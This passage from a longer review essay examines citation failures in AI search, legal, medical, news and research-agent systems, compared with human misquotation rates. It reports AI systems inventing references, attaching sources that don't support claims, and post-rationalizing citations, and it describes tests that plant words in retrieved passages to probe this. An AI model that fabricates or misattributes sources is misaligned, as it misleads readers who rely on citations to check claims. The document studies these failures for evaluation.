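The two audits have similar headlines but report very different rates. Topaz's team found about 57 invented references per 10,000 papers in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues put the rate in PubMed Central, the same biomedical archive, at 0.27% of references in August 2025. At about 51 references per paper in their sample, that is roughly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, over twenty times as many. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes a difference in method that probably explains much of the gap. Topaz's team, in the *Lancet*, counted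 a reference only if its identifier led to a record that didn't match and its title was also missing from the main databases, so they would have missed many inventions. Zhao and colleagues' method could pick up other changes in what people cite. Both audits found a steep rise, and the true rate probably lies somewhere between their estimates.

Expert readers often miss invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports 100 of them across 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, though each paper had gone through three to five reviewers. *GhostCite* (2026) reproduces an example from that conference, a paper on "adaptive watermarking for source code protection" credited to Alex Brown and James Wilson in the *Journal of Software Engineering*. Nothing about the reference would make a busy reviewer suspicious. Topaz himself told 林 (2026),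 in an interview for *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that a chatbot had added an invented reference to a commentary he was polishing. He said he had missed it despite checking all the references, and the journal's editor found it.

### Where the challenge goes

If nobody carried out the traffic survey, nobody asserted that the bridge carried 9,000 vehicles a day, and nobody licensed the operator or Tom to repeat it. Whoever had to justify the figure before the citation still has to. So far, citing the invented survey has the same effect as citing nothing.

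A fabricated citation also does harm that a missing one doesn't. The *Lancet* letter quoted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* states that each reference "implicitly asserts that a verifiable source exists". On that view, the operator has claimed both that the traffic figure is 9,000 and that the survey exists, and the second claim is false even if the first is right. ACL, a computational linguistics conference, similarly calls a citation a "formal assertion" of a relationship between works. Its organisers found citations to non-existent literature in over 100 accepted papers in 2026.

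The false claim about the survey misdirects anyone who doubts the figure. Without a citation, Tom would know that he had to ask the operator or count cars. The invented one leads him to write to the county instead, and when the county can't find the survey, he may well suppose that somebody has lost it. Ettien, Downing and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, mention the time that library staff and users lose looking for articles that don't exist. In their 2024 tests, every invented title looked relevant to the question, but not every real one did. An invented source can fit a claim perfectly because the model made it up for that claim.

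A reader who doubts an invented reference may end up asking a real person to defend a paper she never wrote. Zhao and colleagues found that when invented references name real authors, these tend to be prominent, with 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable real references. Identifiers can also mislead. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* reports that GPT-4o supplied a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, with 33 invented references, and 21 of those DOIs opened a real article on something else. Most readers would assume the DOI had been mistyped and still believe the source exists.

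### The easiest failure to fix

An operator could reply that invented sources matter less than they seem to, because software can catch them. A program can check whether a web address opens without understanding the subject. Zhao and colleagues agree that verifying that a citation exists is among the easiest problems of this kind, but they consider it much harder to catch real sources that don't support the claim.

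Rao and colleagues' repair experiment supports the reply. They wrote an 83-line link checker and let three models use it on their own answers to 435 ExpertQA questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the detailed results still list 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as probably invented, possibly because they include links that the model proposed and later dropped. The checker also couldn't classify between 10% and 20% of links, though most of those probably work. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the checker but kept proposing addresses that the checker had already flagged, for up to 14 rounds.

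References without links are harder to check. Badalova and Mayr tested five checking tools on 104 references, 33 of them faulty. The most sensitive tool caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. At that rate, an author with 50 sound references would have to defend about 25 of them. In a separate test, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) found that only 5.1% of the references flagged as phantoms were pure inventions. Most of the rest were real papers whose details the software had garbled when it read the PDF.

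The databases are also becoming less reliable for checking whether a source exists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar that match no real publication and appear there only because other papers cite them. Their own method accepts a title as real if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it consistently, so an invented title would pass if enough papers copied it from one another.

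An operator is still responsible for checking links, which is easy and mostly works. An invented link is, if anything, harder to forgive because the operator could have caught it before Tom clicked.

But a checker repairs the link and leaves the sentence unchanged. Suppose it flags the traffic survey, and the model searches again and finds a real page that mentions 9,000 vehicles. Tom can now check the figure against that page, but he still doesn't know where it came from, since the model wrote it before seeing the page. The repaired answer also doesn't show that the first source was invented. If Ana had named a physiotherapist who turned out not to exist, then named another, Tom would want to know who had told her to use heat. An operator could give him a similar chance to question the figure by removing the sentence along with the link, or by noting that its original source did not exist.

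## Whether the source says what it is cited for

Any link checker would pass the citation in the bridge answer, because the inspection report exists and the link opens it. But the report records one cracked beam, not the two in the answer.

### Precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence, and citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. In the bridge answer, two of the three citations, those in s1 and s3, support their sentences, so precision is 2/3. Only those two of the four sentences are fully supported, so recall is 2/4. The citation in s2 lowers both measures because it does not support its sentence, while the missing citation in s4 lowers only recall.

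Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) define both measures for AI search engines in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. They point out that an engine could get high recall by citing every web page after each sentence, but its precision would be very low. An engine could also add a citation only to its safest sentence, which would give it perfect precision and poor recall. They therefore combine precision P and recall R in a single score, F₁ = 2PR / (P + R). For the bridge answer this is 4/7, or about 0.57.

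Liu and colleagues have a separate rule for citations that support only part of a sentence. Suppose a sentence says that cycling improves heart health [1] and lowers cholesterol [2], and each source mentions only the benefit it is cited for. The two sources support the whole sentence only when taken together, so both citations count as correct. Precision is (F + J) / N, where F is the number of citations that fully support their sentence alone, J is the number that do so only jointly, and N is the number of all citations. The inspection report partly supports s2, since there was a crack, but no other citation supports the claim about the second beam. The report's citation therefore counts as a failure, and the bridge answer scores (2 + 0) / 3.

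Precision is closer than recall to the support condition of deferral, because it estimates how often a challenger who checks the cited source will find the claim there. Recall also covers sentences that give a challenger no source to check.

### Who judges support, and how they go wrong

Both numbers depend on someone comparing each sentence with its source. The 34 people who did this for Liu and colleagues used the "according to" test that Rashkin and colleagues devised. They took about four minutes per answer, which included rating its fluency and usefulness, so they can't have read long pages closely. A hurried judge can miss the passage that supports a sentence, or see the word "crack" and stop reading. When three people judged the same answers, they agreed with each other on more than 82% of judgments.

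An entailment model is a classifier that decides whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Qian and colleagues built software that joins the passages a sentence cites, uses such a classifier to check whether the sentence follows from them, and deletes the sentence if it doesn't. This costs far less than paying people to check. But these classifiers have trouble with sentences that draw on several passages, and they can also be too literal. One might reject a sentence giving the total running time of the *Lord of the Rings* films because a reader has to know which films make up the trilogy.

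Language models can supply that kind of background knowledge, but they too readily accept a source on the right topic. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) corrupted real citations from American court opinions and legal briefs, changing some to a different case and others to the wrong page of the right case. Fourteen model configurations caught at least 93% of the citations to an unrelated case, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The error about the two beams resembles a wrong page because everything matches except the detail that matters.

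Stricter judges catch more errors but also reject more sound citations. On the court opinions, GPT-4o caught 60.6% of the wrong pages and rejected 34.9% of the valid citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% and rejected 4.1%. (Some of the misses may not have been mistakes. Three legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels only 84% to 88% of the time.)

A judge's missed errors and false alarms can cancel out. Suppose 20 of 100 citations are bad. A judge that catches half of the bad ones and wrongly rejects a tenth of the 80 good ones will report 10 + 8 = 18 bad citations. That total is nearly right, although almost half of the citations it rejects are good. A published support rate can therefore be reasonably accurate even if the judge is unreliable on individual citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested models as checkers on 1,300 excerpts from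 legal briefs. GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F₁ score was only 55.0%, which implies that about three in five of its warnings were false alarms.

### AI search engines in early 2023

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines in February and March 2023. The queries ranged from ordinary Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam.

| Search engine | Citation precision | Citation recall |
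|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| Perplexity | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 11.1% |
| Average | 74.5% | 51.5% |

About a quarter of the citations did not support the sentences they were attached to, and nearly half of the sentences lacked full support. In one answer, an engine wrote that the James Webb telescope had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, but the NASA page it cited reported that Webb had confirmed its first exoplanet, a different achievement.

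People found the engines with worse citations more useful. Across the four engines, the correlation between citation precision and perceived usefulness was −0.96. Four engines is a very small sample, but Liu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Bing Chat stayed close to the wording of its sources, which made it easy for its citations to support what it said. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied well-supported statements about biological evolution, which didn't answer the question. An engine could raise its precision this way without giving better answers.

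### Legal research tools

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested tools whose makers had told lawyers not to worry about unsupported citations. LexisNexis, for example, promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The researchers asked 202 legal questions and graded the answers by hand. They called an answer "misgrounded" if it cited a source that did not support it, "ungrounded" if it gave no source for a key claim, and hallucinated if it was either false or misgrounded.

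By this definition, slightly more than one in six answers from LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI were hallucinated, and the rate was similar for Ask Practical Law AI, a tool from Thomson Reuters. The rate was one in three for the AI research tool in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' main legal database. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low partly because it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

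Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court held. In another answer, it said a court had recognized players' full property rights in things they made in the game *Second Life*, when the court was only describing what the defendant, the company behind the game, had announced. The opinion contains nearly the same words as the answer, so even a careful reader would have to notice that the court was attributing them to the company.

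LexisNexis could say it kept its promise because its links opened real documents. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool could keep the same promise by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*. Lexis+ AI once described a rule about searching cars as good law and cited the decision that had overturned it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should ask whether an authority licenses a claim in the right jurisdiction and at the right date. Lawyers need to know that, but it goes beyond whether a source supports a claim, because a case may say exactly what a lawyer cites it for and no longer be the law.

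Westlaw's tool also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after writing the text and suppresses any case that the database has flagged as bad law. Such a filter would improve precision by removing a bad citation, but it would leave the bad sentence in place and remove the lawyer's only clue to the error.

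Later evidence on these tools is thin, and neither of the two papers discussed here gives an error rate. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes asking AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis about a temporary insanity defence in Missouri and getting a reasonable-sounding answer that misstated the case it cited. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions a federal court that in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author had taken propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

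Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) is more encouraging. It gave about 200 legal research questions to three legal AI products, ChatGPT, and lawyers working without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. All four AI products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and they beat the lawyers on both accuracy and the quality of their cited authorities. But the score for authorities also measures how relevant and valid the sources are, so it isn't a support rate. At least one participating company is a Vals AI customer. The test didn't include LexisNexis's or Westlaw's tools, so it can't show whether their 2024 rates have fallen.

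### Medical and news answers

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gave three language models ten search tools and asked them unsolved research questions in biomedicine. The models produced 4,863 citations, of which only about 0.7% had invented identifiers. One of the models, GLM-5.1, also served as the judge. It read the titles and abstracts of the real papers and found that 15.9% did not support the claim they were cited for. In one case, a model reported that a vaccine was about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19 and linked to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly right and the model named the right trial in its text, but it attached the wrong identifier.

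The 15.9% rate depends heavily on which model is the judge. When Jeong used Claude Opus 4.7 instead, the rate fell to 10.6%. People without medical expertise who checked a sample flagged fewer citations than the models did. Their agreement with the two judges was weak to moderate (0.29 and 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). About 11% of the extracted claims were only fragments of references, which the judge marked as unsupported because they contained nothing to assess. Jeong extracted those claims again before calculating the final rates.

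The failure rate also differed among the three models. By the first judge's count, 13.1% of DeepSeek-V4's citations failed, compared with 20.2% of Qwen3.6's and 56.7% of GLM-5.1's, though GLM-5.1 had only 97 citations.

The larger uncertainty is about partial support. In Jeong's detailed results, the first judge found full support for 37.4% of the real citations and partial support for 46.7%. (The paper's text gives 28.1% for partial support without explaining the difference, but the detailed shares add up to 100%.) Under Liu and colleagues' rule, a partly supporting citation counts as correct only if other citations support the rest of the statement. The precision of these models could therefore be anywhere from 37% to 84%, depending on how many of the partly supporting citations meet that condition.

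*When fluency outpaces provenance* reports a similar result from SourceCheckup, another test of medical answers. Valid links did not ensure that the sources fully supported the answers, even for models that retrieve documents.

For news, the largest study here is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union with the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini 30 common news questions, such as why the United States bombed Yemen. They rated 2,709 answers and found a significant sourcing problem in 31% of them. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

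A significant sourcing problem could be an unsupported claim, a missing source or a source that nobody could verify. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini credited a Radio France programme but linked to a video from a British newspaper, *The Telegraph*, which contained none of the information. The programme was satire, so even the correct link would have led to a source that was not meant to be taken as fact.

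The study may have made such errors more likely by asking the assistant, in each question, to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. This could lead the assistant to credit the broadcaster with things it never reported. The raters worked for the organizations whose reporting was being cited, which gave them a motive to be strict but also made them well placed to know what their colleagues had published.

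### Where in a system the error arises

The studies so far treat a system as a single author, but deep research agents often divide the work among several agents, each with its own instructions. Searchers condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a game of telephone and distinguishes four ways an agent can go wrong, which the bridge answer can illustrate.

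| Error | What it would look like |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The notes mention one cracked beam, and the orchestrator writes two |
| Reliance on uncited input | The notes give 9,000 vehicles without a source, and the orchestrator uses the figure |
| Uncited output | The notes cite the council minutes for the 14 million dollars, and the orchestrator drops the citation |
| Insufficient citations | A sentence needs both the inspection report and the minutes, and cites only the minutes |

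In the last two cases, somebody outside the system can justify the claim, but the reader doesn't learn who.

Hirsch and colleagues traced the faulty sentences in a finished report back through the agents that produced it. They first checked whether the orchestrator's sentence followed from the material it had received and carried the right citations. If so, they checked the agent that had supplied the material, repeating this until they found the error. They tested three leading open-source systems on 20 research tasks. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The judge was GPT-5 mini, whose verdicts matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sampled sentences.

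In AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 30% of these were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. The orchestrator's share was this high even though it made mistakes in only 30.9% of its sentences, compared with 70.8% for the researcher agents. One reason is that much of what the researchers write never reaches the report. The method may also overstate the orchestrator's share somewhat, because the search stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator repeats it without a citation, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator.

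The agents that worked from one document at a time were the most reliable. AI-Q's searchers made errors in 3.8% of the extracts they copied from single pages, but in 62.0% of the sentences that summarized several pages. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's own notes by number instead of a source. TrajectoryKit, which uses a smaller model, typically invented a precise statistic and attached it to a source that didn't contain it. Its reports still scored about as well for general quality as MS-Agent's, so a reader could hardly have guessed the difference in recall from the writing.

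Hirsch and colleagues then tried two repairs on AI-Q, using 50 tasks. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the sources instead of the researchers' notes, and the other added an instruction not to use information without a citation. Each raised recall from about 65% to 70%. Precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and to 91.0% with the instruction. The standard errors for recall are between three and four points, so some of the gain in recall may be due to chance. But adding one sentence to a prompt is so easy that operators have little excuse for not trying it, even if only part of the gain is real.

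### Why the rates differ so widely

| Systems | What the study counted | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Four search engines, 2023 | Citations | 25.5% |
| The same four search engines | Sentences | 48.5% |
| Three legal tools, 2024 | Answers that were false or misgrounded | 17% to 33% |
| Four news assistants, 2025 | Answers with a significant sourcing problem | 31% |
| Three biomedical agents, 2026 | Citations with no support at all | 10.6% or 15.9% |
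| Three deep research systems, 2026 | Sentences | 41% to 93% |

Much of the variation comes from what the researchers counted. In the bridge answer, one of the three citations fails and two of the four sentences lack full support, so the failure rate is 33% by citation, 50% by sentence and 100% by answer. Long answers do worst when researchers count whole answers. If each citation had a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others, an answer with ten citations would have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of containing at least one failure. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and those of Lexis+ AI 219, which probably accounts for some of the gap between the two systems.

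Missing citations explain many of the worst scores. *DREAM* (2026) gave two open-source research systems about 5 and 1 out of 100 for citation integrity, mainly because they rarely attached a source to a claim. Yet one of the two scored highest for factual accuracy among the three systems compared. Its claims were often true, but someone who challenged one would usually have had no source to consult.

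How well sources support an answer also depends on the question. The engines Liu and colleagues tested fully supported 63.4% of their sentences on searches that had a short answer in Wikipedia, but only 44.3% on the Oxford essay questions. Jeong chose questions that nobody has answered, for which a fully supporting source may be hard to find.

The rates are closer together among the studies that count citations. AI-Q's precision of 87.6% before the repairs means that about one citation in eight failed, which is between Jeong's two estimates. A failure rate of roughly a tenth to a quarter seems a fair guess for a system that makes a serious attempt to cite. Some systems do much worse, and Rasheed and colleagues report that DeepTRACE, an audit of deep research agents, found citation accuracy as low as 40%.

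### How often people misquote their sources

Medical researchers have checked each other's citations since the 1980s. They call it a quotation error when a reference does not support the author's claim, even if the author quotes no words from it. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies of about 32,000 quotations and estimated that 16.9% were wrong. About half of the errors (8.0% of all quotations) were major, which usually means the source seriously conflicts with the claim or doesn't address it. Some authors, for example, made claims about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, and cited sources that never mentioned it. In one minor error, an author wrote of "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

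These rates also depend on what people count. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) put the total error rate at 25.4%. The later estimate is lower because the counting changed, not because authors became more careful. Some studies had reported only how many references they checked, and authors often cite the same reference several times. When Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of quotations in those studies and recalculated the result for the original 28, they got 17.0%. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* made a similar correction and arrived at 14.5%. Individual studies still vary so much that a new one could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%.

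Papers about unsupported citations can also misreport their sources. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) states that Magesh and colleagues found "fabricated citations in 17–33% of responses". The source exists and the numbers are right, but Magesh and colleagues counted answers that were false or misgrounded, most often with no suggestion that a case had been invented. A reader who relied on that sentence would look for the wrong fault in these tools and might think a database lookup would fix it.

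The human error rate of 16.9% and Jeong's 15.9% for models cover different errors. The human figure includes minor errors and second-hand citations, while Jeong's leaves out partial support. The human rate for major errors is a closer match, and it is lower than the models' rate, at 8.0% against 10.6% or 15.9%. The best of the three models, DeepSeek-V4, had a rate of 7.6% according to the more lenient judge, which is about the human level. If partial support counts as an error, the models' total is 62.6%, far above the human rate. Some of that gap may come from the method, though, since Jeong's judges usually read only the abstract and the missing detail may have been further down in the paper.

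Baethge and Jergas note that none of the human studies measured how often authors left out a citation where they should have given one, so those studies offer no figure comparable to recall.

### Whether models face a stricter standard

In one respect they do. Liu and colleagues want a search engine to cite a source for every statement about the world, and they give "The Pope is Catholic" as an example. No medical journal requires this of its authors. But an author who leaves a sentence uncited can still defend it when a reader writes to her, just as Ana can tell Tom that she saw the shutters come down. If nobody is ready to defend a model's sentence in this way, the citation is the only defence the reader will get, so it seems reasonable to demand more citations from the model.

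For precision, there is no such reason to treat models differently. A source either supports the claim or it doesn't, whoever cites it. A medical author and a model that each get one quotation in six wrong are equally imprecise, though the consequences of their errors differ.

Every reader of a journal article sees the same misquotation, so someone who notices it can publish a letter to warn the others. A model may write a new sentence for each user in a private conversation, so a user who notices a misquotation can't warn the next person who asks the same question. Small failure rates also matter because models give so many answers. If a system produced a million citations a day and 10% didn't support the claims they were attached to, that would be a hundred thousand faulty citations a day.

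Citation errors may be easier to correct in models than in human authors. Baethge and Jergas found no improvement in human quotation accuracy over the decades their studies cover, despite the attention misquotation has received. An operator can change how its system cites for all users at once, as the experiment with AI-Q suggests, whereas nobody can change how every medical author reads. In the BBC's own tests of news assistants, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37% between the first round, published in February 2025, and the second a few months later, according to the EBU. (The second round used the free versions of all four assistants, so the rounds may not be perfectly comparable.) This advantage depends on the operator checking whether sources support the claims they are cited for, not only whether the links work, and acting on the results.

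When a person cites a source, readers also know who is responsible for the citation. A medical paper carries its author's name, and a reader who finds that a reference does not support a claim can ask the author to explain. Verma notes that American lawyers have a professional duty to verify that an authority supports their claim before they file it. With a commercial search tool, the nearest equivalent is the operator. But Jeong tested models that anyone can download and run, so the operator may be a hospital or a university department that did not build the model and has never tested its citations. The developer can deny responsibility because it only published the model, and so can the operator because it only installed it. Unless one of them accepts responsibility for the answers, a doctor who finds an eye study cited for a claim about vaccines has nobody to ask for a better source.

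## Whether the answer came from the cited source

A citation can be wrong about where a sentence came from even when the source is real and supports the sentence. The bridge answer cites a newspaper report for the March 2021 closure, and the report gives that date. But the model may have learned the date in training and not used the report. Ana made a similar mistake when she credited her physiotherapist with advice that came from her football coach. Her deferral failed only the inheritance condition, which requires that the speaker got the claim from the source she names.

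### Two ways to arrive at the same citation

Wallat and colleagues define a faithful citation in three parts. Suppose a search retrieves a set of documents A, and the model writes a statement s and cites document aⱼ for it. The citation is faithful if:

1. aⱼ is in A;
2. aⱼ supports s;
3. aⱼ had a causal effect on s.

Published support rates concern only part 2. To illustrate part 3, Wallat and colleagues imagine a user who asks for the capital of Germany. The model answers "Berlin" and cites document 1, which gives Berlin as the capital. If the model took the answer from document 1, the citation is faithful. If it already had the answer from training and then found a document that agreed, it post-rationalized the citation. The reader sees the same correct citation either way. Document 2 contains only the remark that Berlin has the best night-life. A model that just looks for the word "Berlin"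 may cite document 2 instead, and a reader who opens it can see that it doesn't support the answer.

Wallat and colleagues think a model answering from its training should cite itself or omit the citation. Naming the training text instead might not help, because nobody could defer to a text whose content has nothing to do with the output. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguish sources that corroborate an output from training texts that contributed to it, and they note that methods for finding the contributing texts can pick out unrelated ones.

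The finished answer looks the same whether or not it came from the cited source, so researchers have to alter the documents and see what changes. Wallat and colleagues derive two tests from their definition. If researchers alter the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or find other grounds for it. If they add irrelevant material, the citation should not change.

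### Planting words in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues ran the second test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They collected its answers to real users' questions and picked out short cited phrases, such as "Emperor penguin". They added each phrase to the end of a different document and asked the question again. When the new answer repeated the original statement, the model cited the altered document as the source of that statement 12% of the time if the document was random. The rate was 55% if the model had earlier cited the document for something else, and 57% if it had judged the document relevant without citing it.

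The paper's abstract reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That overstates the result, because 57% is the rate after someone has planted words in the document most likely to attract a citation. It doesn't measure how many citations in ordinary answers are post-rationalized.

### The same test with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test in September 2026 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, and added a control. Their main version has four steps:

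1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. Software takes four consecutive words from one of these sentences (the four with the most characters) and adds them to a passage that the answer did not cite.
3. The model answers again with the same instructions. The passage it first cited is still there.
4. The researchers find the new sentence that best matches the old one and check whether it cites the doctored passage. They then subtract how often this happens when nobody has planted anything.

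As a formula, the effect of planting is

Attr = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control).

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, which had mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary instead.

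In this version the control rate is zero by design. Removing the four words restores the original input, and the model, which the researchers set to make no random choices, gives its original answer. The control matters more when the researchers add the words to a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. The model then cites the doctored passage somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time, which is below the control rate of 100%. If the researchers count only citations on the matching sentence, planting the words raises the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

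Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers. The table gives the effect of planting in a passage that the answer did not cite.

| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
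| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The training left the rates about the same. The only change that chance doesn't easily explain is R-Search's three-point rise on RAGTruth, which is a change for the worse. The study would probably have detected a change of seven points or more, so it could have missed a small improvement. The result isn't surprising, because an agent earns its full reward for a right answer even if it cites the wrong passage. But the agents were trained to run their own searches over several steps, and here they had to work from five fixed passages. They might cite differently when they choose what to read.

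The much lower rates on RAGTruth are harder to explain. Its passages come from the web instead of Wikipedia and its answers are longer, but Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which difference matters. Either way, the 14% figure shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of the model.

### What a moved citation shows

Khan and Bhuyan write that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. The experiment supports a weaker claim, that about one citation in seven moves when someone plants four words (one in eleven on QAMPARI). The model's first citation, to the passage about Ledger, may have been faithful. A citation that doesn't move may also be post-rationalized. For example, a model could recall Ledger from training and then look for the passage with the most matching words. It would pass the test as long as the real article matched better than the doctored one. The rate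 of post-rationalization could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in the table.

Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that once the words are in the doctored passage, a model that cites it may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They haven't checked a sample by hand for how often this happens. This explanation would fit a complete planted statement quite well, but it doesn't fit "Heath Ledger plays the", which doesn't name the film. Another problem is that they always put the words at the end of the passage, where a model may be more likely to attend to them.

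The models are also small, with about 7 billion parameters. Command R+ is much larger and had higher rates, but the two studies planted different phrases and counted differently, so comparing them gives little evidence about the effect of size.

Some related evidence comes from GPT-5.4, a larger commercial model. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) saved the model's web searches and looked for pairs of pages that supported the same fact. They rewrote one page of each pair twice, once as plain prose and once with headings and lists, and had the model write its answer from each version. The page received about half a citation more per answer when it had headings and lists, against an average of about three. The share of answers that cited the page at all changed by 4.5 percentage points, which could be chance. When they reran some of the trials without changes, 15% of the decisions about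 whether to cite the page were different.

Selvam and Ghosh don't claim to show which page the model relied on. But if layout and luck help decide which of two agreeing pages the model cites, a reader shouldn't assume that the answer came from the cited page.

### Changing or removing the source

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used the first of Wallat and colleagues' tests. They took a number, usually a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model that repeated the false number, for example by writing that Apple released the first iPhone in 1967, had taken it from the passages. A model that kept the original number had used its memory (what it learned in training). For example, one still wrote that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037 when the passages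 now gave 1866, and it cited two of those passages.

Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory, depending on the model. The rate rose with size in the Qwen family, from 1.2% for a model with half a billion parameters to 13.3% for one with 14 billion. Size doesn't fully explain the rate, since Llama-3.1-8B had the highest of the six models, nearly twice that of a Qwen model of about the same size. The four larger models attached citations to between 89% and 100% of their claims from memory, about as often as to claims from the passages. A reader therefore can't tell from a citation whether a claim came from the passages or from memory.

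These rates depend on how wrong the false date is. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate rose from 4.6% when the researchers moved the date by two to five years to 16.3% when they moved it by more than a century. Rejecting an absurd date shows good judgment, and Abbas and colleagues accept that they are partly measuring resistance to contradictory evidence. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave a better response, repeating the false date but objecting that the source looked wrong, for example when the passages put the last season of *Jersey Shore* in 2029.

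The most encouraging result is that a model often takes its answer from the document even when it could have answered without it. With no passages, the 7-billion-parameter model could produce the right number for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passage for 191 of these. This also makes post-rationalization hard to detect from the model's output probabilities, which are better evidence of what the model could have remembered than of what it used.

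Abbas and colleagues add that checks for support can't detect the problem, and that the classifiers they tried did no better than chance. They say this is because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with it. That explains ordinary answers well, but not their experiment, in which no passage still contained the remembered date. A competent classifier should have detected the contradiction. The failure looks more like the trouble Verma's checkers had with wrong page numbers, where everything matched except one detail.

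Researchers can also remove the source instead of changing it. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz, 2026) tested an agent that uses a 119-billion-parameter model to explore a network of linked facts. Removing the entries it had cited changed 76% of its answers and cut its accuracy from 76% to 36%. Removing a similar amount of uncited material at random changed 31% of the answers and didn't reduce accuracy. The agent evidently needed what it cited. It had also visited about ten entries per question that it didn't cite, and removing those lowered accuracy to 68%, a difference of two answers in a test of only 25 questions. The researchers had also excluded questions the model could answer unaided, where post-rationalization is most likely.

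Results for sound and video are mixed. In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models to cite the seconds of a recording that each sentence came from. They then hid those seconds and measured how much less likely the model's answer became. For Qwen2.5-Omni, hiding the cited parts of audio clips had about a third of the effect of hiding the parts that the researchers' own method picked out. For another model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, hiding the cited parts of videos and documents had a larger effect than hiding the parts their method picked out. Some of Qwen2.5-Omni's citations were not based on the audio at all, since 32 of the 120 audio answers in which it cited a time span just repeated the example in the instructions.

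### How one small model decides to cite

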